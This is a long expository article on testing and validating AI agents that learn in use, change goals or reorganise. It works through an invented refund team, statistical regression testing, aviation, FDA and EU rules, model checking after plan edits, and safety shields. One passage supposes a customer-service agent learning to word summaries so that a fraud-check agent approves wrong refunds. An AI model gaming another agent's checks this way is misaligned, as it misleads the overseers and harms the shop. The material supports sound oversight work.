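# Testing and validating agents that learn, change their motivation and work in changing organisations

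## Why learning agents break the assumptions of software testing

Before people rely on a software system, verification checks that it meets its stated specification, and validation checks that it does what its users and other stakeholders need. A system can pass one and fail the other. For example, a refund service may meet its specification by answering every request within a minute, but it fails its users if it refuses every request. Engineers developed most verification and validation methods on software that stays the same between testing and use, whereas agents change after testing when they learn from their own work, take up new goals, and join or leave groups of other agents.

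### Basic terms

A technique is any method of verification or validation, from mathematical proof to monitoring a running system. Testing is the usual one, as Winikoff and Cranefield note in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*. *Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as running a program on a finite set of cases, chosen from a usually infinite number of possible executions, to see whether it behaves as expected.

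That definition leaves the tester with two problems. The first is deciding whether an observed behaviour is correct. The means of deciding is called the test oracle, and it can be a stored answer, a formula or a person. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that without an automated oracle, a human has to decide. The second problem is choosing which cases to run. A coverage criterion is a rule about which parts of a system's structure or behaviour a set of tests must exercise. For instance, branch coverage requires the tests to take both sides of every yes-or-no decision in the code.

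An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Several agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another form a multi-agent system. Much of the older research concerns BDI agents, whose design separates beliefs, desires (the agent's goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). A BDI agent typically picks its plans from a library that a programmer wrote. In many newer agents, a language model makes the decisions. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, treat such an agent as a software system made up of the model, the code that carries out its actions and stores its records, and the interfaces to its tools. This matters for testing because a new prompt or tool interface can change behaviour that testers had already accepted, even when the model stays the same.

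Motivation is whatever leads an agent to adopt, rank or drop goals, whether a designer wrote it or the agent learned it. An organisation is the set of roles, rules, permissions and lines of delegation that connect agents. Deployed learning is any change to an agent's model, memory, tools or workflow that comes from its experience in use.

Deployed learning rarely means that the language model itself is retraining. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, observe that the parameters of a deployed model typically stay fixed, and that what changes is mostly the material around it. They write the state of an agent at step $t$ as

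$$A_t = (\Theta_t, M_t, T_t, W_t),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the model, $M$ for memory, $T$ for tools and skills, and $W$ for the workflow. The agent carries out a task and leaves a trace of what it did. Feedback on the trace arrives, an update mechanism proposes candidate changes, and a selection rule picks one of them or none. Committing the choice gives $A_{t+1}$, the agent that meets the next customer. An agent based on a language model that goes round this loop is a self-evolving agent. A program that only looks things up in a fixed archive is not, however large the archive.

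### An invented example: the refund team

In this invented example, an online shop runs three agents. The customer-service agent reads messages, looks up orders and can issue refunds. It also keeps a memory of past cases, which it consults when a new one looks similar. The fraud-check agent examines refund requests and approves or rejects them. The supervising agent assigns roles by deciding which agent handles which cases and who may approve what. The shop's specification contains a few firm properties (precise statements about behaviour that a tester can check), including "never refund the same order twice" and "no refund above $200 without a fraud check". It also contains vaguer wishes, such as treating customers fairly.

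Researchers already use settings close to this one. In the benchmark *τ-bench* (2024), agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists refunds among the actions those agents can take and policy violations among the failures the tasks expose.

### Four assumptions

Conventional testing leans on four assumptions:

- The system under test is the system in use.
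- The specification stays fixed.
- The same test gives the same result every time.
- Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole.

None of these assumptions was ever strictly true. Companies patch their products, customers change their minds, and integration testing exists because components that work separately can fail together. But in ordinary software, a person usually makes the change, knows about it and can order new tests. That safeguard is much weaker with learning agents.

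Software testing assumes that the system in use is the same as the one tested. Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, recall the traditional rule that a certified product must not be modified, and note that automatic updates to the critical software of autonomous vehicles already violate it. Even a planned update can make it unclear which version is in use. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic updated a research system whose agents worked on long tasks. Because an update could catch agents halfway through a task, the team ran old and new versions side by side and shifted the traffic over gradually.

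Engineers made those changes, but an agent that learns after deployment changes without them. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, ask, "When an agent changes its own behavior, who audits that change?" The refund team's customer-service agent may pass every test on Monday, store two hundred cases by Friday, and treat a Friday request differently because of something it stored on Wednesday. *Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems* (Abbass, Harvey and Yaxley, 2018) illustrates this kind of change with a diagram of two regions, one for all behaviours that satisfy the hard constraints and one for the behaviours the system actually produces. Learning moves the second region, so some old violations disappear, new ones appear, and the system loses some acceptable behaviour. The diagram is conceptual and not based on measurements, but it shows how an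 old test report can both list violations that no longer occur and miss new ones.

A changing organisation breaks the same assumption even if no agent learns. If the supervising agent adds a second customer-service agent for the holiday season, nobody has tested the new team. Sifakis and colleagues expect autonomous systems to routinely create and delete agents, and sometimes to alter their own architecture.

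A change in an agent's motivation can break the assumption that the tested system is the one in use, or the assumption that the specification is fixed. Suppose the customer-service agent has two goals, closing cases quickly and limiting the shop's losses, and experience leads it to rank speed higher than before. If the shop still wants what it wanted before, the specification holds but the agent has departed from it, so the tested system is again not the one in use. Now suppose the shop wants the agent to set its own priorities as conditions change, with speed first in the holiday rush and caution first during a wave of fraud. Then a test that expects one particular decision is wrong part of the time, and the specification has to describe which goals the agent may adopt and when. Sifakis and colleagues address this harder case when they describe agents that manage sets of goals which evolve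 and may conflict.

Specifications also change for reasons outside the agent. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a workshop of specialists in formal methods and in agents, expect developers to revisit the properties they check in response to experience in use, new laws and shifting social views. They add that operating outside the conditions first envisaged can invalidate earlier results. A reorganisation also changes the specification, on a smaller scale. Once the supervising agent gives the customer-service agent authority to do its own fraud checks, a large refund that bypasses the fraud-check agent may be correct, although it would previously have been a violation. The test oracle therefore needs a record of which agent held which role when each action took place.

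The assumption that a repeated test gives the same result fails first and most visibly. *AgentAssay* (2026), a proposal for regression testing (checking whether a new version is worse than the previous one), notes that the same input can lead an agent to use different tools, reason differently and give a different answer. It therefore makes little sense to compare the output with one expected answer or to give a single verdict of pass or fail. Huo and colleagues compare the result to "flaky" tests, which pass in one run and fail in the next with no change to the program. They add that several answers may all be acceptable, which makes the oracle harder to write.

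An organisation can go wrong while every member passes its own tests. The customer-service agent might learn that the fraud-check agent approves nearly any request that mentions damage in transit, and start wording its summaries accordingly. The refunds would then be wrong, even though the customer-service agent's replies remain polite and prompt and the fraud-check agent still applies the rule it was tested on. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) argue that engineers cannot validate multi-agent systems "once and for all" at certification if the agents develop and exchange plans as they go, so such systems need renewed validation while they run. A changing organisation adds to the problem because the combination of agents that testers examined together may not last.

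There is also the sheer number of behaviours an agent can produce, which strains any coverage criterion even when nothing changes.

### Randomness and learning are different problems

Running more tests helps with unpredictability that comes from randomness, but not with every kind. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an unchanged agent can handle the same request well nine times and badly the tenth. Repeated runs measure how often it fails. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends them for this reason, with more runs where results vary or mistakes would do more harm, and with the minimum acceptable results set before testing starts.

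*τ-bench* offers a useful measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at a task. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and the benchmark averages this over its tasks. Say the customer-service agent handles a difficult refund correctly in 8 of 10 trials. For one attempt the estimate is 80%. For four attempts in a row it is 70/210, or one in three. A shop that handles such requests all day should care more about the second figure, and a single test run would have revealed neither.

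The formula assumes that the ten trials are independent and examine the same agent under the same conditions. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) states that repeated evaluations count as independent draws from one distribution only for a fixed current agent. If the refund agent writes to its memory after every trial, the tenth trial examines an agent with nine more experiences than the first, and the average doesn't describe the agent at any one point. The tester can make the figure sound by wiping the memory between trials, as standard benchmarks do, but it then describes the agent only at one moment. A thousand runs on Monday's agent will measure Monday's failure rate very precisely, but how well that rate predicts Friday's depends on what the agent learned in between.

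*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that separates learning from random variation. Agents work through a sequence of simulated trading tasks with five opportunities to update their memories, skills or workflows. The benchmark saves a snapshot of this stored material before the first update and after each opportunity, then tests a read-only copy of each of the six snapshots on tasks that never feed back into the learning. Repeated runs on one snapshot show how much results vary by chance, while differences between snapshots may show learning. A rising score alone does not prove it, so the researchers also run an agent that never updates and switch off the learned material to see whether the gain disappears. Testing for learning therefore requires tests spread over time as well as repeated ones.

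The order of an agent's experiences also matters, because each update shapes how the agent handles the next experience. Two identical copies of the refund agent, placed in two shops, can therefore become different agents that need different tests, which randomness alone would not cause in a frozen agent.

### How the question stood in 2012

Researchers anticipated many of these problems before language models arrived. In *Conducting Verification and Validation of Multi-Agent Systems*, Al-Neaimi, Qatawneh and Al Saiyd (2012) insist that verification and validation should be continuous rather than a separate phase. Their guidelines call for checks from planning through requirements, design, implementation and application, and a change at a late stage sends the developers back to an earlier one. The checkers should be independent of the developers. They also say the outcome should not be simply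 "correct" or "incorrect", which is hard to reconcile with their later demand that the system be "100% correct". Testing the agents individually is not enough, they warn, because "Successfully testing each agent does not imply credibility of the system."

They sort the available techniques into four families:

| Family | How it describes the system | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Mathematical notations such as Z and B | Allows automated reasoning and proof of complex properties | Needs great detail; end users struggle to approve it |
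| Semi-formal | Diagrams with a defined syntax | Guides the work better and automates some checks | Checking several properties means combining results by hand, where mistakes hide |
| Hybrid | Diagrams for discussion, formal notation for analysis | Stays usable while allowing near-formal analysis | Depends on which properties clients and developers think to check |
| Conventional | Ordinary language, free-form pictures, observation of people at work | Easy to use | Guarantees no shared understanding and depends on personal skill |

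This classification is based on the notation people use to describe a system. It helps a team decide how to write down and check a design, but it is much less useful to a team whose agent has recently started to behave differently. The paper discusses change, but only the changes that people make to requirements, designs and code.

In the last sentence of their conclusions, Al-Neaimi and colleagues list four topics for future work: the motivation of agents, their learning capabilities, "agents for different organization" and the choice of technique during validation. They do not analyse these topics. The paper contains no definition of motivation, no experiment on a learning agent and no procedure for choosing a technique beyond the advice to fit it to the objectives, the problem domain and the architecture. The phrase about organisations is ambiguous, since it could mean agents built for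 different companies or agents working under different structures.

In hindsight, the sentence listed the gaps accurately. Research on building and testing agents has since become a large field. Ge and colleagues review 355 papers, with testing as the largest topic. They also find that controlled evaluations are common but evidence is scarcer from sustained operation, which is when learning, shifting goals and reorganisation affect how agents behave.

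There are now three competing views on how to validate learning agents. The first is to stop the agent from learning in use, so that every change comes as a new version with its own tests. The second is to let the agent learn but guarantee a few critical properties whatever it learns, such as never refunding an order twice. The third is to keep testing the agent for as long as it is in use, and to change the tests as the agent and its organisation change.

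## The case for freezing the agent and testing each version

Developers can still improve a frozen agent. They collect records of its work, use them to build a better candidate away from customers, test the candidate and release it as a new version. Nothing in the agent changes between releases, so the agent that passed the tests is the one that serves customers, and the usual ways of gathering evidence about software apply to it.

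Freezing the agent removes much of the trouble with testing learning agents. Repeated runs test the same agent, so a tester can fairly average the results. When a refund goes wrong, engineers can load the version that issued it and try the case again, or restore the previous version while they look for the cause. Whoever approves a release audits the change, which answers the question that Huo and colleagues raise about auditing.

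Researchers can sometimes prove that a fixed system has certain properties. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI statistically, reports that researchers proved exact safety properties of a neural network built for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. They used a solver, a program that searches for any input that would break a stated property and proves the property if none exists. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) gives the number of properties as ten. Such a proof holds only for one set of weights, so every retraining requires a new one. The method also requires full access to the weights, which a shop that rents its language model from a supplier does not have, so the refund team will have to get most of its evidence from tests.

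A language model's answers still vary randomly after the agent is frozen, but the probability of each response to a given input stays constant, and a tester can estimate it.

### What has to stay fixed

The weights of a deployed model rarely change, so freezing only the weights does little to keep the agent fixed. A release also has to include everything else that shapes the agent's decisions.

To freeze an agent, an organisation that calls a supplier's model over the internet needs to specify an exact model version and fix the sampling settings, because the supplier may replace the model without notice. *AgentAssay* opens with an illustration in which an agent routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday, the supplier silently updates the model, and by Wednesday the agent routes only 71% correctly. The frozen release also includes the prompts and any examples or policy documents that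 the software inserts into them.

A growing memory can do harm even if the weights stay fixed. The refund agent can keep a read-only copy of past cases, and it can make notes during a case as long as the software deletes them when the case closes. It also needs live order data to work. A workable rule is to treat facts about the current order as input and lessons from other orders as memory, to be added only in the next release.

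For tools, developers have to freeze the descriptions as well as the code, because the agent reads the descriptions when it decides what to do. The workflow includes roles, permissions and the order of steps, so the whole refund team has to be released as one unit. If the supervising agent may reassign roles, the developers can either forbid this between releases or list the permitted arrangements and test each one. They can handle changes in the priorities among goals the same way. A shop that wants speed first in December and caution first during a fraud wave can include both settings in the release and test the agent under each.

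The evaluator should stay fixed as well. If a language model judges whether each reply is acceptable, a new version of the judge can change the scores even if the agent stays the same.

Current tools do not cover all of this. *AgentAssay* defines an agent as a prompt, a set of tools, a model and the logic that coordinates them. This definition omits memory, so the paper's statistics suit the refund agent only if the tester resets or locks its memory before each run. Huo and colleagues find no comprehensive framework for managing variation across prompts, models, tools, memory and outside services together. They also say developers lack a practical way to replay a failed run closely enough to turn it into a regression test.

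### What regulators allow

In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a concept paper on machine learning that covers only systems whose model is "frozen" at approval, which excludes systems that learn in operation. At first, the agency will not accept even frozen models in the components with the most demanding safety levels.

EASA's proposed rules follow this approach. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation trade press, quotes the agency as saying that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Learning would happen offline, updates would go through a controlled and documented process, and systems would be monitored in service for any decline in performance.

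These texts are not yet binding. EASA published the rules as a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and plans a second notice to connect them to existing aviation law. In June, EASA (2026) released a new edition of the concept paper for comment. The new edition adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. An agent can do all of this learning before release, so the addition need not mean allowing learning in flight. At a conference in September, EASA (2026) still described both documents as proposals.

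The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a more flexible approach to regulating medical devices. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let it approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use. Nonbinding FDA guidance, final since December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The guidance allows for updates that software makes automatically and for updates that differ between hospitals. The FDA therefore asks the manufacturer to fix the limits of change and the tests in advance, but does not insist on freezing in EASA's sense.

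The EU AI Act also permits learning in use. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A refund agent would create such a feedback loop if it stored its own refusals as precedents and so refused more and more similar requests. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. But for systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

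The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages, and most of those for high-risk systems were due in August 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing them, and in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, Articles 15(4) and 43(4) do not yet bind providers, although THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) reports that some new rules began to apply on 2 December 2026. The two articles would probably not apply to the refund team anyway, since the high-risk list covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

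### Testing one version

*AgentAssay*, which Varun Pratap Bhardwaj published in March 2026, sets out a procedure for agents whose runs vary. The tester first writes a scenario: an input, the properties that a good response should have, and an evaluator that marks each run acceptable or unacceptable. The agent then attempts the scenario $n$ times from the same starting state. If $s$ of the $n$ runs are acceptable, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is

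$$\frac{s + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{s(n-s)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

This is the Wilson interval, which behaves better in small samples than the simpler textbook formula. The tester compares it with a threshold chosen beforehand. The version passes if the whole interval lies at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval straddles the threshold, the verdict is "inconclusive". Here is what happens to an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs when the threshold is 85%:

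| Acceptable runs | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

An ordinary test report would have recorded a pass after 50 runs, with 90% against a target of 85%. The inconclusive verdict keeps the team from treating a small sample as proof, but they must still decide what to do when the testing budget runs out.

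Rare failures need far more runs. Suppose the refund agent handles 300 independent test requests without refunding any order twice. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01,$$

so the shop can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is three divided by the number of runs. At 500 refunds a day, a rate of 1% would still mean five double refunds daily. To bring the bound down to one in a thousand, the agent needs about 3,000 clean runs. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

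The bound also depends on where the requests came from. Testers who run one request 300 times learn only about that request, while those who draw 300 requests at random from real traffic learn about traffic of that kind. Neither method covers every possible input, which is why *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* considers statistical testing alone insufficient for certifying a neural network in an aircraft.

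### Comparing a new version with the old one

Before a release, the usual question is whether the new version is worse than the one in service. Say the old refund agent succeeded in 95 of 100 runs and the new one in 88 of 100. The pooled success rate is 183 out of 200, or 0.915, and the standard test statistic is

$$z = \frac{0.95-0.88}{\sqrt{0.915 \times 0.085 \times \left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}} \approx 1.8.$$

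The usual 5% threshold is 1.96, so the fall is not statistically significant, even though failures more than doubled, from 5 to 12.

The verdict depends on which test is used, so the tester should choose the test before seeing the results. Otherwise, a team could pick whichever test gives the answer it prefers. The threshold of 1.96 is for a two-sided test, which detects a change in either direction. *AgentAssay* uses a one-sided test, which detects only a decline and has a threshold of 1.64, so the same fall is significant. But *AgentAssay* also accepts Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, and the one-sided version of that test gives a probability of about 6%, again just short of significance.

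To avoid flagging trivial falls, *AgentAssay* reports a regression only if the fall is statistically significant and at least $\delta$, the smallest fall the team cares about. A new version passes only if the test finds no significant fall and used enough runs that it would probably have detected a fall of $\delta$. With $\delta$ at 10 percentage points, the drop from 95 to 88 is inconclusive under either test.

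How many runs would have been enough? For an old success rate $p_b$ and a new rate $p_c$ that is lower by $\delta$, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_b(1-p_b)+p_c(1-p_c)\,]}{\delta^2}$$

runs, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a false alarm and $\beta$ the accepted chance of missing a real decline. With 5% for the former and 10% for the latter, detecting a fall from 95% to 88% takes 268 runs of each version. A fall from 95% to 93% takes about 2,400.

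Those small falls matter because they add up. An agent that loses two percentage points at each of five releases drops from 95% to 85%, and a small test comparing each version with its predecessor could easily miss every drop. Developers can also compare every release with the saved results of an early approved version. About 150 runs of each version would be enough to detect the full ten-point loss.

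Testing many scenarios makes false alarms more likely. If a team tests 50 independent scenarios, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound release has a 92% chance of failing at least one. *AgentAssay* applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence, and therefore more runs, from each scenario to keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole suite at 5%.

### Stopping early

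Since every run costs money, it makes sense to stop testing once the answer is clear. *AgentAssay* does this by adapting the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that has slipped to 80%, with the same error rates as before. The tester keeps a running score that starts at zero, falls by 0.12 after each success and rises by 0.69 after each failure. Testing ends with a pass when the score reaches −2.25 and with a fail when it reaches 2.89. An agent can therefore pass after 20 straight successes or fail after five straight failures.

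On average this takes about 54 runs, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with roughly 100 for a fixed-size test. (*AgentAssay* gives an average of 34 for the worse agent in its worked example, but its equations give 54.) *AgentAssay* reports a larger saving in its experiments, 78% of trials. Under the settings above, an agent that never failed would need 20 runs instead of 100, which is about the same saving. A team whose agent has a success rate close to the threshold will probably save less.

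The experiments comprised 7,605 trials across five language models and three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and writing code). Two other methods account for the rest of the reported savings, which range from 78% to 100%.

One of them summarises each run as a "fingerprint", a short list of numbers describing which tools the agent used, how long it reasoned and how it structured its answer. Comparing fingerprints detected changes 86% of the time in cases where comparing pass rates detected none. This is a useful early warning, but someone still has to check whether the agent's behaviour has become worse or is just different.

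The other method applies certain tests to recordings of earlier runs. It needs no new runs, which explains the 100% figure. It works well for checking a new rule against old behaviour, but recordings of the old version cannot show what a new prompt will do, so somebody has to run the new version first.

### What freezing costs

The most obvious drawback of freezing an agent is that it stops learning between releases. If fraudsters start sending a shop the same doctored photograph of a broken vase, a learning agent might catch the third attempt, while a frozen one keeps paying until the next release. Supporters of freezing reply that a later release can still include the lesson, after it has been checked. Without that check, an agent that learns from the fraud might also learn to reject every customer with a broken vase. How much the delay matters depends on how fast conditions change compared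 with the release schedule, and a shop can measure its effect by running a learning copy and a frozen copy on the same recorded cases. The supporters' reply is weaker where the benefit comes from adapting to one site or one customer, because each would then need its own version.

A frozen agent's failure rate can still change when its surroundings do. EASA warns that AI systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context and data quality. Suppose the refund agent mishandles 10% of requests about damage in transit and 0.5% of all others. When damage claims make up 2% of traffic, its overall failure rate is about 0.7%. If the shop switches to a courier that damages more parcels and these claims rise to 20% of traffic, the unchanged agent's failure rate more than triples, to 2.4%.

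Supporters can accept this and still argue that freezing helps. When results worsen and the agent has not changed, engineers know to look at the courier, the customers or the tools, whereas with a learning agent they would have to suspect the agent as well. Engineers can also state the conditions under which the tests count, such as a maximum share of damage claims, and monitor whether they still hold. EASA's proposals combine a frozen model with monitoring for this reason. The monitoring is necessary because conditions may change after the tests, and the results may then no longer apply.

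Another objection to testing each version is the cost. *AgentAssay* estimates that a check with 50 scenarios and 100 runs of each costs $25,000 to $75,000 for a complex agent on a leading model, at $5 to $15 a run. With weekly releases, that comes to between $1.3 million and $3.9 million a year. Yet the paper's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each, and at that price the same check costs about $150. Cost is therefore a serious objection for agents that work for hours on expensive models, but a minor one for an agent that answers a refund request in a few steps. Stopping tests early reduces the cost in both cases.

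Agreeing limits on change in advance can reduce the wait for permission, which is another part of the complaint. A plan for the refund team, modelled on the FDA's, might let developers add examples to the agent's memory every week from closed cases reviewed by a person. Roles, tools and the $200 limit would stay the same. The plan would specify the tests each update must pass and the result that would require the team to restore the previous version. The shop could then improve its agent weekly without seeking approval each time, although it would still pay for the tests.

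The limits are hard to choose. Even a plan that allows only 200 new memory entries permits a vast number of different agents, and the approver has seen test results for only one. Testing before each update fills part of that gap. For the most serious failures, the shop may want a limit that holds for every version of the agent, such as a block in the payment software that rejects a second refund on the same order.

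## The case for guaranteeing critical properties whatever the agent learns

A block on second refunds works whatever the customer-service agent has learned. Some researchers extend this idea as an alternative to freezing the agent. The agent keeps learning in use, and the developers guarantee a few critical properties, either by proving them again after each change or by blocking any action that would break them. The agent can then learn from a new fraud without waiting for a release, but it still can't refund an order twice.

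### Model checking

Much of this work relies on model checking, a technique that builds a finite model of a system and searches every state the model can reach. A test suite samples a system's runs, whereas a model checker covers all the runs of the model. If it finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that leads to it.

For one order in the refund team, a model might record three yes-or-no facts, giving at most eight states: whether the amount exceeds $200, whether the fraud-check agent has approved the refund, and whether the shop has paid it. The checker starts with a new order, tries every action any agent could take, records the resulting states, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. If an agent can issue a refund in any reachable state where the shop has already paid, the property "never refund the same order twice" fails.

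Properties with "eventually" need a different search. For "the shop eventually pays every approved refund", the checker looks for a loop in which an approved refund stays unpaid. It needs a loop because at any single moment the payment could still arrive, and a finite model that runs forever has to return to earlier states.

### Checking a plan again after the agent edits it

Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, applied model checking to agents that learn while in use. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human. Gordon considers the law too general to implement and replaces it with narrower properties that a program can check, such as "Never delete a user's file."

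Each of Gordon's agents follows a plan in the form of a finite-state automaton. The plan has a fixed number of states, edges that lead from one state to another, and a condition on each edge that specifies which actions trigger the move. Designers check the plans before deploying the agents. After that, an agent learns by editing its plan, one edit at a time, and one of the agents checks the result. If the check fails, the learning agent has to try a different edit or repair the plan, though she leaves methods of repair to later work.

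In her running example, two rovers and a lander explore a planet. The far rover collects samples and delivers them to an intermediary rover, which delivers them to the lander. The lander receives samples, transmits data to Earth or pauses. Gordon wants the team to satisfy two properties:

- The intermediary never delivers while the lander transmits.
- Whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives.

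Both properties concern several agents, so Gordon combines the plans into a product. Each state of the product consists of one state from each plan, and a joint move is possible only if it satisfies the conditions in all three plans. The rovers have two states each and the lander has three, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. Her model checker confirmed that the original plans satisfy both properties.

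Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks, and the lander deletes the action "transmit" from its plan. Write $L(S)$ for the set of all action sequences that a plan $S$ allows, and $L(P)$ for the set of sequences that satisfy a property $P$. The original plan passed its check, so $L(S) \subseteq L(P)$. Deleting an action can remove sequences but cannot add any, so for the new plan $S'$

$$L(S') \subseteq L(S) \subseteq L(P).$$

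The property still holds, so nobody has to run the checker again. This argument works for any property and any size of plan, and it also applies to the product. But a plan that allows no sequences at all satisfies every property, so Gordon says the learner must also check that the edited plan is not useless.

Now suppose the lander learns to go on transmitting instead of switching to reception. In the original plan, if the lander transmits while the intermediary receives, the lander moves from its transmitting state to its receiving state. The edit deletes that edge and keeps the lander in the transmitting state. Within its own plan, the lander can do nothing after this edit that it could not do before, so every "never" property of that plan survives. The team, however, can now go wrong:

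1. The far rover delivers, the intermediary receives and the lander transmits, all in the same step.
2. The intermediary moves to its delivering state. Under the old plan the lander would have moved to its receiving state at the same moment, but now it stays in its transmitting state.
3. In the next step the intermediary can only deliver, and the lander may transmit. The team's rule forbids exactly this combination.

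Gordon uses the edit to show that a new joint state becomes reachable, and the violation follows from the actions that her plans allow in that state. Her proofs sort edits by how much checking they need:

| Edit | One agent, or a team that shares one joint plan | Agents that edit separate plans |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an edge or action, or narrow a condition | No check needed | No check needed |
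| Move a condition to an existing edge, or to a loop back to the same state | Check "eventually" properties only | Check both kinds |
| Add an edge or action, or widen a condition | Check both kinds | Check both kinds |

Moving a condition can break an "eventually" property because the new loop may let the agent wait forever.

### How much faster the new check can be

When an edit does need a check, Gordon's algorithms use the fact that the old behaviour has already passed. They start at the states the edit affected, follow the changed action first, and search onwards from there. This always finds new violations of the kinds of property she studies, but in the worst case the edit affects so much that the search takes as long as a full one.

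If a team shares a joint plan and an edit widens the condition on one edge, the algorithm can check the edit with a few comparisons and no search. For a "never" property, it checks that none of the newly allowed actions is forbidden. For an "eventually" property, it rejects any edit that might let the agents skip a required response or that adds a new event requiring one. Some of the rejected edits would have been harmless.

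This shortcut gave Gordon her most striking result, running about half a billion times faster than the full check. She generated random plans for three agents with 45 states each, combined them into a joint plan, and averaged the times over 30 runs with five "eventually" properties. The full check took 2,871 seconds (about 48 minutes), and the shortcut took six millionths of a second.

The figure makes the shortcut look better than it is, for two reasons. First, half of the shortcut's verdicts were false alarms, compared with a third when the agents had 25 states each. Gordon replies that an agent could try a long series of edits, and accept the first one that passes, in far less time than a single full check takes. Second, the full check used for comparison was slow because it found more than 12,000 violations per run on average, and each one can trigger another search. In a different experiment,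 where the edits happened to cause no violations, a full check of plans of the same size took 0.77 seconds. Compared with that check, the shortcut would be about a hundred thousand times faster.

The refund team resembles agents that edit separate plans, for which the speed gains were smaller. With 45 states per agent, Gordon's algorithms were about 8 times faster than a full check for "eventually" properties and more than 200 times faster for "never" properties. The full check took less than a second, so speed would not be the main obstacle for a team this small.

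For a larger team it might be, because the number of joint states is the product of the numbers in the individual plans and so grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three agents with 45 states each have about 91,000 joint states, and six have more than eight billion. Researchers can shrink such searches, and by 1994 they had checked a system with 10<sup>120</sup> states, but Gordon notes that few of the methods are fully automatic and that none suits plans that keep changing. Choosing a narrow property to check often helps more. To check for double refunds, the shop needs to model only one order and the agents that can act on it, however many customers it has.

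A greater difficulty for newer agents is that Gordon's method needs an explicit plan. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot assistant that suits the method well, in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. High-level rules control the robot, and its users can add new behaviours built from existing ones. The researchers used model checking on its decision-making and provided support for verifying the users' additions. An agent based on a language model has no such rules to check. A new entry in its memory may change how it answers many different messages, and no edge in an automaton represents that change.

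Such an agent's workflow and permissions can still be written as a plan, so the method is useful for reorganisations. If the supervising agent withdraws another agent's permission to issue refunds, the edit is a deletion and the critical properties still hold, although the shop should make sure that somebody can still issue refunds. If the supervising agent lets the customer-service agent do its own fraud checks, the edit adds an action, and the team needs to check the properties again before the change takes effect.

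### Shields

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces actions that would break a safety property. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to reinforcement learning after engineers had proposed them for ordinary systems. A shield monitors the agent's proposed actions and the state of its surroundings without needing access to the agent's inner workings, so it gives the same protection whether the agent has changed its model, memory, tools or priorities. For example, a customer-service agent that starts to prioritise speed over limiting the shop's losses still faces the same restrictions.

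Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a water tank. A learning agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy, but the tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve also has to stay in each new position for three seconds.

The designer first writes these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For example, $G(\text{level} < 100)$ means that the level is always ($G$) below 100 litres. The rules must be safety properties, meaning that any violation shows up within a finite number of steps. A shield cannot enforce a rule that something must happen "eventually" without a deadline, because there is never a point at which the agent has definitely failed.

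Next, the designer writes an abstract model of the environment, a rough description of what could follow each action. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The model does not cover energy use, which the agent has to learn.

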